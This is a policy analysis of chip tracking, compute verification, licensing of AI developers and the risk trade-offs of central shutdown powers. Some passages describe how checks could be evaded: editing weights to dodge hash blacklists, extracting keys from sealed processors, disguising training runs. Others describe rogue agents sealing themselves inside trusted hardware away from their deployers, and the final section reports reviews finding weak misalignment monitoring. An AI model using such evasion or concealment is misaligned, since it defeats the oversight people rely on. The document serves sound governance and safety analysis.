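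Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for confirming the chips' identity and location in government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not said what share of its chips that is or when the requirement starts. According to TechInformed, which cites a Reuters report, the tool estimates location from the communication delay between the chips and servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's technical description shows that the tool collects far more than a location check needs, including power use, temperature, errors and how hard each chip is working, though not the customer's code or data.

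The Chip Security Act could soon require a check of this kind for exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, has backed a group of chip bills that his committee wants in the annual defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, lists the Chip Security Act among these bills and writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed.

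The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and timed signals, and would give it a year to impose one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill specifies "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so an owner might have time to move anything incriminating.

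### What attestation can prove

Remote attestation is a signed report from a chip that lets a distant party check what hardware or software is running. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When someone requests a report, the chip summarises its configuration and signs the summary with that key. The recipient then compares the summary with a list of expected values. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia supplies the key, publishes the expected values and runs the service that compares them, so anyone relying on the result has to trust Nvidia for all three. The tool offers attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chip.

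A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. With attestation, it could let a developer prove that it had run a particular safety test on a model without handing over the weights. Ansari thinks this needs more research before regulators could depend on it, partly because Nvidia's version did not support work spread across several chips. That limit may be easing, since Intel now lists attestation for groups of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. But a leading training run uses thousands of chips, and a regulator would need assurance about all of them.

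Attestation is better at recognising approved models than banned ones. A chip can report a hash of a model's weights, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a trivial edit would get a banned model past a blacklist. A regulator could instead allow only approved models, but this would be a far bigger power than banning a few dangerous ones, because every home-made or slightly modified model would need official permission to run.

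Sealed processors also have a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from Intel's older version, SGX, for example by measuring small variations in timing or tampering with the processor's voltage. In October 2025 university researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine. That may not worry a bank renting a server from a reputable cloud company, but a regulator would be checking the machine's owner, who always has physical access.

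### Recognising a training run from outside

Training usually keeps many chips busy for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them, whereas a model that answers users has busy and quiet hours. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and how hard the chips were working, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

That figure comes from customers who were not trying to hide. The classifiers do worse when a customer splits a training run between several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against disguised runs. Outsiders also have to trust whoever supplies the data, which is a problem if an AI company owns the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all traffic between a cluster and the outside world as a partial remedy. Inspectors would get raw evidence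 of how the owner had used the cluster, and the two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trusted.

### Replaying part of the training

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a company had trained after it finished. As Ansari describes it, software built into each chip would save occasional snapshots of the weights and store a hash of each one. The check would then go roughly like this:

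1. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect the stored hashes.
2. The developer accounts for the hashes by producing a record of the training run, with its data, settings and full snapshots.
3. On a cluster that both sides trust, they rerun short stretches of the training and see whether each snapshot leads to the next.

The hashes alone reveal nothing useful about the weights, and the full record goes only to the shared cluster. The sample of chips can also be small. If a hidden run used 10% of a company's chips, a random sample of 29 would include at least one chip from that run about 95% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁹).

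Setting up a cluster that two rival governments both trusted would be difficult. Reruns also seldom match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to exploit that. Shavit left the design of a provably secure protocol to future research, and Ansari rated the idea as still at the research stage in 2026.

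### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's work

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a shared cluster. The developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to a model, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then prove that a given answer came from that model. Anyone checking the proof would have to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the chip maker or the developer.

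These proofs take far more computing than the work they check. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their method, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of text through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself takes less than a second on a modern chip, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long. Faster methods have appeared since, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave the proof taking about ten times as long as the work it checked. That might be acceptable for one important medical decision, but not for everything a busy agent does. At the 2024 rate, proving a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the equivalent of about 10²⁹ operations.

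A proof also covers only the computation somebody chooses to prove. A company could prove that an approved model wrote one email, then use a different model to write the next thousand.

### Guarantees built into hardware

Some researchers propose building the rules into the chip's hardware. In the FlexHEG design, a small "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors all instructions and data going in or out. It could count operations or confirm that a run used only permitted data, then release a signed statement instead of the data. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets or blow tiny fuses.

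James Petrie, who co-wrote the FlexHEG proposal, has also designed a simpler system of thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip. Each block holds an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works and that only a signed licence can renew. A chip has enough room for these blocks. Ansari puts each one at under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

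Ansari cites an estimate that chip features for checking computing without reading what runs on it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely as owners replaced old chips. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the features would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Existing chips count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably alter them.

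Permanent hardware is also hard to fix if its cryptography is broken. Petrie's design stores the authority's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and uses elliptic-curve signatures to check licences. If Valsorda is right that attackers can now break common elliptic curves, someone could forge licences for such chips, and the only complete repair might be to replace them.

### Eight chips and a thousand years

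Most of these techniques suit large training runs, but a rogue agent may need only one server. An eight-chip server would take centuries to reach Egan and Heim's threshold, and even longer to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 applies. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is used at 40% of capacity on average, the time is:

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,000 years

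A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about 12,500 times the capacity of this server.

Yet the server could support many agents. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so at the same rate the server could process 16,000 tokens a second, enough for 320 agents using 50 tokens a second each. In practice, the chips' memory speed would usually keep the server well below that rate, but even a tenth as many agents could run a sizeable fraud.

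| Technique | What the checker learns | Whom people must trust | State in late 2026 | What it would show about this server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Rough position | Chip maker and timing servers | In use | Nothing odd, if the server is where it should be |
| Attestation in sealed hardware | Hardware and software, perhaps the model's hash | Chip maker | In commercial use; too weak for hostile owners | Which model is running, if the owner cooperates |
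| Workload classification | Type and timing of the work | Cloud company | Works on cooperative customers | Probably that it runs a model, not for what purpose |
| Shavit's snapshots | Hashes, then details of sampled training | Chip software and a shared cluster | Research | Very little, because it trains nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a chosen computation was correct | The mathematics and checking software | Too slow for routine use on large models | Nothing, unless somebody makes a proof |
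| Guarantee processor | Whatever the rules require it to report | Its designers and manufacturer | Research | Depends on the rules |

Random sampling fails for the same reason. Inspectors would have to examine about 31,000 of 100,000 chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of this server's eight. Measuring power use does not help either, because an eight-chip server draws around 10 kilowatts, or 0.01% of the supply of a 100-megawatt data centre.

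To catch the server within 30 days, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 8 × 10²¹ operations, some 12,000 times below California's. A cloud company with a million chips could run 125,000 such servers, and any customer who kept one busy for a month would exceed the threshold. The rule would then cover universities, hospitals and many small software firms.

Exceeding the limit would not be grounds for suspicion, because a fraudulent agent and an honest customer-service agent put much the same load on a chip. To tell them apart, investigators would have to know who was paying for the server or read what the agent was writing. Reading it would seriously intrude on privacy. Checking a credential when someone rents a server is cheaper and reveals much less.

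### A permit that reveals nothing

Good cryptography can protect a customer's privacy and still leave someone else able to shut down the customer's computing. For example, if a chip stops unless it receives a signed permit each week, the permit issuer could shut it down by withholding the permit, without learning anything about what the chip was doing.

Several proposals combine checks with the power to disable or slow chips. IAPS describes "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify. Ansari cites a scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A fault at the office that issues licences, or an attack on it, could have the same effect as an order to shut down.

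Petrie and his colleagues suggest that some operations should need approval from several governments, and Buterin's emergency plan would require three international bodies to sign. Sharing the power makes it harder for one government to punish an opponent, but it doesn't protect a country or company that all the signatories want to stop. Nobody has built a working system of this kind. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown anyway, because it would give whoever controlled it leverage over them.

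Verification doesn't have to include an off switch, since a failed check could lead to an inspection or a fine instead. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's tracking service has no kill switch. The program that customers install, whose source code Nvidia has published, can read information from the machine but not change its settings. But a government could order a manufacturer to add a shutdown feature to the software later. The safeguard would be stronger if the chip had no circuit that could shut it down.

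### Hardware that hides an agent from its deployer

Trusted hardware can also protect a rogue agent. An agent in a trusted execution environment can seal its keys and working state, so even the person who launched it can't inspect what it is doing. Hu and Fangting point out that Spore.fun's agents already run on a blockchain secured with such hardware.

A sealed processor protects secrets, but its host can still disconnect it if investigators find the machine. The agent may, however, have left an encrypted copy of itself elsewhere. The chip maker could also stop vouching for that processor, and businesses that rely on attestation would then no longer accept the processor's reports. This gives the chip maker another power over its customers, including those who use sealed hardware to protect medical records.

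### Tests that would settle it

Location checks would be the easiest to test. A regulator could put 1,000 chips in known places, pay a skilled team to make some appear to be elsewhere, and publish how often the team succeeded. A similar test would show whether workload classifiers can still identify a training run when the customer disguises it.

For rogue agents, the important unknown is how much a cloud company can learn about a server's use without reading what runs on it. Researchers could test this by renting a few hundred single servers and running ordinary agents on most of them and agents that simulate fraud, with actors as the victims, on the rest. The companies would see only power use, network traffic and payments. If they could identify the simulated fraudsters with few false alarms, governments could find at least some rogue agents without pervasive monitoring. If not, these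 techniques would still be useful for checking large AI companies, but a law that adopted them to catch rogue agents would not achieve that purpose.

No experiment can show whether a future government would misuse a remote off switch. But a chip maker could build a chip that proves its location and has no such switch, and pay outside engineers to look for one.

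## Whether licensing and registration would protect large AI companies from competition

Complying with a new rule costs money, which a large AI company can afford much more easily than a small one. Critics therefore suspect that the leading companies would welcome licensing because it would keep competitors out. There is fairly good evidence that compliance costs hurt small companies, but many critics overestimate the evidence that the leading companies want licensing.

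### Regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets a regulator or legislature to serve the industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his view that regulation is usually "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. The paper argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

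In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a policy counts as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it.

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. In the 1960s, owners of small American coal mines accused the large mines and the miners' union of agreeing on wages that small mines could not afford. Large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton, so higher wages hurt them less. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman later named this strategy "raising rivals' costs".

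An AI licence could have the same effect. Suppose it costs $5 million a year, including fees, tests and lawyers. That is 0.005% of revenue for a company earning $100 billion a year, but half the revenue of a company earning $10 million. If both keep 20% of revenue as profit before this cost, the large company's profit falls from $20 billion to $19.995 billion, while the small company's $2 million profit becomes a $3 million loss. The large company could recover the $5 million with $25 million in extra sales, less than the combined revenue of three such competitors.

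The small company suffers because the cost is fixed. A fee of 0.005% of revenue would cost it only $500. Real compliance costs tend to fall between these two cases, rising with a company's size but more slowly than its revenue. In a survey of American community banks, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that compliance made up 8.7% of non-interest costs at banks with under $100 million in assets and 2.9% at those with $1 billion to $10 billion.

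A $5 million licence would mainly hurt companies that adapt existing models or build agents from them. If training a leading model costs $1 billion, the licence adds only 0.5%, and a company that can raise $1 billion can presumably raise another $5 million.

### What AI companies have asked for

Critics' best evidence is the Senate testimony that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in May 2023. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, recommended that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him telling senators that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for such work. He also said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

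The proposal would have suited OpenAI. Altman told the Senate that the company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. He said OpenAI kept the weights of its strongest models within the company and its partner Microsoft, partly to protect its intellectual property. A licence that required testing and secure weights would have changed little at OpenAI, but would have seriously hindered a competitor that wanted to publish its weights.

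However, OpenAI stopped asking for licences. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025). Asked whether the government's standards institute should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Fortune (2025) contrasted these remarks with his testimony two years earlier.

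Altman has since become friendlier to government review. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September he called the Trump administration's review of the forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". That review was voluntary, so his praise does not mean he favours licensing again.

A company that saw licensing as its main protection would probably have kept asking for it as competition grew. OpenAI seems to have acted more like a company that supports strict rules while they are distant and resists them as they get closer. But it may also have changed its view of the risks or adjusted to a new administration.

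The large companies also disagree with one another:

- Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It later proposed rules of its own, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the company as on the defensive after the text leaked.
- A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with the other companies over it.
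- Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies urged the government in July 2026 not to restrict open-weight models broadly, according to Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*.

Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and advertises its attention to safety. Critics can therefore allege a selfish motive for supporting a rule as easily as for opposing it.

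*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds many urgent calls for regulation and varied proposals, but no clear rules. Some smaller competitors, including the Canadian developer Cohere, have objected to these calls.

American companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not whether they support those bills, so lobbying records do not establish their motives. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, though that covers every subject it lobbied on. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. These figures show that companies have a lot of access to lawmakers,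 but not what they ask for in private.

### Experts who feared weak rules more than licences

Wei and colleagues tried to find out by holding 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts who had watched the lobbying. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks in the United States and Europe. None was working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

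Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought AI developers had no reason to build regulatory barriers yet, because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought the cost of training was already a much higher barrier than regulation.

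The point about unsuccessful products is out of date, since the leading developers now have large businesses to protect. The sample was also small, and the experts were informed outsiders who may have misjudged what the companies intended. Still, they had little reason to protect the companies, and most did not believe the popular theory that big AI companies want heavy regulation. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence.

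The interviews suggest subtler ways to gain an advantage. One former congressional staffer thought a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies influenced which problems lawmakers discussed. Companies also withheld information, paid for academic research and hired former congressional staff.

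*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of the industry. It examines news coverage of major AI events and, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture similar to methods used by tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can show how companies seek influence, but it is poor evidence of whether a particular rule would reduce competition.

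Even a clearly self-interested proposal may be right. DuPont, the largest maker of the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The resulting treaty still protected the ozone layer. A company's motive is a reason to check its claims and the details of its draft, but not enough reason to reject the policy.

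### Market concentration after Europe's data-protection law

No Western country has tried licensing AI developers, so nobody has measured what licensing does to competition there. The closest well-measured case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to limit the personal data they process and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

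Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded each site's suppliers. One week after enforcement began, the average site used about 15% fewer suppliers.

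The economists then calculated how concentrated the market was, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Each s is one company's percentage share of the market, and N is the number of companies. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four companies with equal shares score 2,500. Squaring the shares gives large companies more weight, so the index rises when customers drop small suppliers and keep big ones.

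| Type of supplier | HHI before | HHI after one week | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Visitor statistics | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook accounted for all of the overall increase in concentration in the first week. Among the remaining suppliers, concentration fell by about 6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

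The law did not tell websites to prefer Google. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have kept large suppliers because they offered better products or seemed legally safer. Businesses might choose AI agents for the same reasons. If a shop were liable for damage done by the agents it admitted, it might accept OpenAI's agent and refuse a start-up's, even if both were registered and the start-up had paid almost nothing to comply.

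Most of the increase had disappeared by the end of 2018. But regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. The market was growing anyway, and the economists had no good group of unaffected websites for comparison. The long-run figures therefore don't show what strict enforcement would have done. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites the 17% increase as a sign that small companies are increasingly disadvantaged, but a one-week change is weak evidence for that.

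There is stronger evidence that the GDPR discouraged new products. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the number of new ones by half. Some of the apps that left may have been misusing people's data, in which case their departure was a benefit. But halving the number of new apps would also have kept out some useful and lawful ones.

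China requires public generative AI services to register, and 346 had done so by the end of March 2025. This is a partial counterexample to the claim that registration protects large companies from competition. A market can be crowded despite a registration rule, although nobody knows how many more services there would have been without it.

### Private gatekeepers for AI agents

Registering an agent should cost much less than licensing a model. The effect of registration on competition depends more on who decides which agents to admit than on cost. A platform that makes this decision could favour its own agent, and a company that certifies agents could charge high fees.

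Disputes over access have already begun, even without a registration law. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its software to get past websites' blocks, and removed it from a list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's and that its software was fetching pages at users' request. Later that month, Cloudflare introduced its scheme for recognising signed agents. Critics objected that developers would have to apply to one private company whose network serves roughly a fifth of all websites. The method is public, so other companies can check the same signatures, but websites that already use Cloudflare will probably accept its list.

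In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts, complaining that it posed as an ordinary browser. Perplexity said Amazon was protecting its advertising income, because agents don't look at adverts. Both complaints may be fair. A shop has good security reasons to want agents to identify themselves, but Amazon also has its own shopping assistant and would benefit from keeping rival agents out.

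Visa and Mastercard launched schemes in 2025 that help shops recognise approved agents, and Mastercard's requires agents to register. An agent that neither network approved would have trouble buying things at most online shops. This might stop some rogue agents from spending money, but it would give the two companies a good deal of influence over which lawful agents succeed.

Security companies could gain too. Sabin lists Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox among the supporters of the Stop Rogue AI Act. Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox sell network security, and GoDaddy sells web addresses and has launched a naming service for AI agents. The bill's guidance on tracking agents would increase demand for such products.

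That is good evidence of a commercial interest in the bill, but not of harm to competition. The guidance would be voluntary for most organisations, and many security companies could sell the tools. Two of the other supporters, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, are advocacy groups. Sabin names no leading AI developer among the supporters, so the companies that profit from identifying agents may differ from those that would profit from licensing requirements for models.

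### Registration with a right of access

The AI AGENT Act would require registration but limit a platform's power to exclude registered agents. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, the June draft would require a large platform that offers its own agent to give outside agents functionally equivalent access. The platform could charge an agent's provider or restrict use if the agent makes too many requests, but it would have to publish the limits and fees in advance.

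A platform could still refuse an agent for privacy or security reasons. It would have to publish its security standards, report the reasons for each refusal, and give the provider time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days). The provider could appeal to the FTC, but the office's summary mentions no deadline for a decision. A start-up that Amazon had locked out for a year might go out of business before it could win its appeal.

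Small providers would have other costs. CyberScoop reports that they would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. Goodman explains that certification by an approved body would create a presumption in the provider's favour if someone accused it of breaking its duties. Certification might therefore become necessary even if the law left it optional. A free certifier would help small providers, as would a rule requiring platforms to accept any FTC-approved certifier.

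Goodman compares the bill to the Carterfone decision of 1968, which made American telephone monopolies let customers connect other companies' equipment. AT&T then made customers rent a protective device for such connections, supposedly to keep the network safe. In the 1970s the regulator replaced this requirement with a public register. Equipment that met published technical standards could connect without the device, and competing manufacturers flourished.

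Registration can therefore increase competition when it replaces a powerful company's private decision with a public test. But agents are harder to test than telephones because the same agent may behave well in one task and badly in the next. This would make it easier for a platform to argue that a competitor's agent was unsafe. Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta.

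### Rules that apply only to large developers

A law could spare small companies much of the burden by exempting them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest applying rules only to companies that spend more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that only five to ten American companies develop the most advanced systems. A $5 million compliance cost would be less than 0.5% of such a company's research budget. Smaller competitors would pay nothing, so the rules would, if anything, put the largest companies at a slight disadvantage.

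They prefer this to a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. Such a threshold tightens as computing gets cheaper, and it can miss capable systems. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in California's SB 1047.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that regulating how people use AI, which Howard prefers to licensing, could be harder on ordinary businesses. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected important decisions about people. They argue that a company might have had to write both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert.

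Large companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there would be few companies to watch. A threshold could also discourage companies from growing. Many French labour rules apply from 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of French companies with 49.

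Companies also lobby over thresholds, and challengers can try to capture a law just as incumbents can. An expert in the study by Wei and colleagues described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

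The greatest weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they recommend investing heavily in protecting infrastructure.

An exemption for small companies would cause a more immediate problem if the aim were to stop rogue agents from renting servers. It would protect competition, but agents could rent from the exempt hosts. Requiring small hosts to check customers too would close this gap but might drive some of them out of business. The government could reduce the conflict by making checks cheap and charging per customer. If a shared service charged $2 per check, a host with 5,000 new customers and $10 million in revenue a year would pay $10,000, or 0.1% of its revenue.

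### The effect on open-weight developers

Licensing could be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, because once they have published the weights, they cannot monitor users, suspend accounts or switch off copies on other people's machines. A rule that required developers to be able to do these things for every advanced model would in effect ban open release, even if the licence fee were small.

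A licensing rule that kept open-weight models off the market would remove an important source of competition. If a closed model becomes too expensive, customers can now switch to an open-weight model and choose among many companies to host it. Start-ups can also adapt an open-weight model instead of paying to train their own. Without these alternatives, large closed-model companies could probably charge more, even if they had never asked for the rule.

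The effect on competition depends heavily on how the rules are drafted. A duty to test a model before publishing it would still allow open release, and a $1 billion spending threshold would exempt many open-weight developers. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would also exempt developers that earn little directly from a model.

If Americans could still download Chinese open-weight models, which an American licence would not cover, licensing would mainly handicap American open-weight developers. If the government also banned the Chinese models, lawful businesses would have fewer alternatives to the large American companies.

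## How to compare the two risks and what limits on power would change the result

Licensing, registration and shutdown powers could all make one kind of disaster less likely and another more likely. A control is worth having if the expected harm it prevents from rogue agents exceeds the expected harm it adds through concentrated power, plus its ordinary costs:

ΔR × H_R > ΔP × H_P + K

ΔR is the fall in the probability that rogue agents cause a catastrophe, and H_R is the harm a catastrophe would do. ΔP is the rise in the probability that someone seizes lasting power, and H_P is the harm that seizure would do. K covers all the control's other downsides, such as compliance work, lost privacy and weaker competition.

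### An illustrative example

Suppose rogue agents carry a 2% chance of catastrophe over some period, and a control removes a quarter of that risk, or half a percentage point. If a seizure of power would be equally bad, a half-point rise in its probability cancels the gain, and the control's ordinary drawbacks then make it a net loss. If a seizure would be twice as bad, a rise of a quarter of a point cancels the gain.

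Ordinary costs can matter a lot. If each disaster is valued at $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the control prevents $500 billion in expected harm. If it costs $200 billion over the same period, it is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of a seizure of power by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The example counts only catastrophes. A fuller comparison would add the fraud and break-ins that the control prevents to the left-hand side, and lesser abuses, such as suspending a campaign group's account, to the right. For a registry of agents, these smaller harms may outweigh the catastrophes, because the registry would probably do more against fraud than against a catastrophe.

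### How the two risks affect each other

A central control system would be a target, so the two risks are linked, although the rule treats them as separate. A faction that took over a shutdown system could turn off the AI that hospitals, newspapers or the police relied on, and a hostile AI could turn off the systems defending against it. An intruder who could edit a registry might list rogue agents as lawful ones. OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared component in July, so such an attack is realistic. In the example, a 1 in 200 chance that somebody captures the system and uses it to seize power would cancel the whole gain, even if every official who ran it was honest.

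A rogue outbreak could also lead to a seizure of power, because a government that could not stop it might impose emergency rule and never give it up. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outbreak serious enough to prompt emergency rule, and 3% of such outbreaks make that rule permanent. This adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a seizure. A control that prevented a quarter of these outbreaks would remove 0.075 points of that risk. It could therefore increase the risk of a seizure in other ways by as much as 0.575 points, instead of 0.5, before the added risk outweighed its benefits.

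Progress in making AI reliably obey whoever controls it could make it less likely to go rogue but more useful to a dictator. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar problem between states, in which a government that loses control of its AI endangers every country, and one that keeps control of a very capable system threatens its rivals' survival.

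### Whether a seizure of power would be as bad

Human extinction would be permanent, whereas people have overthrown many dictatorships, though AI might make dictatorships harder to overthrow. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, expects rulers who gained power through AI to use it to secure their position, so the harm could last a very long time. *AI-enabled coups* adds that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

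But concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. ΔP should therefore count only seizures of power that courts, elections and protest could not reverse. If a licensing office treats companies unfairly for three years and then loses in court, the harm belongs under K.

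### What outside reviewers know about misaligned AI

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed assessments of misalignment risk. In it, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed. But it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

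METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

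The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the process. They judged the risk to be low mainly because current models lack ability, so it could rise quickly as models improve.

A second review, published in November, reached a similar result on the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found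 most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Better access would not solve the measurement problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to pass such tests.

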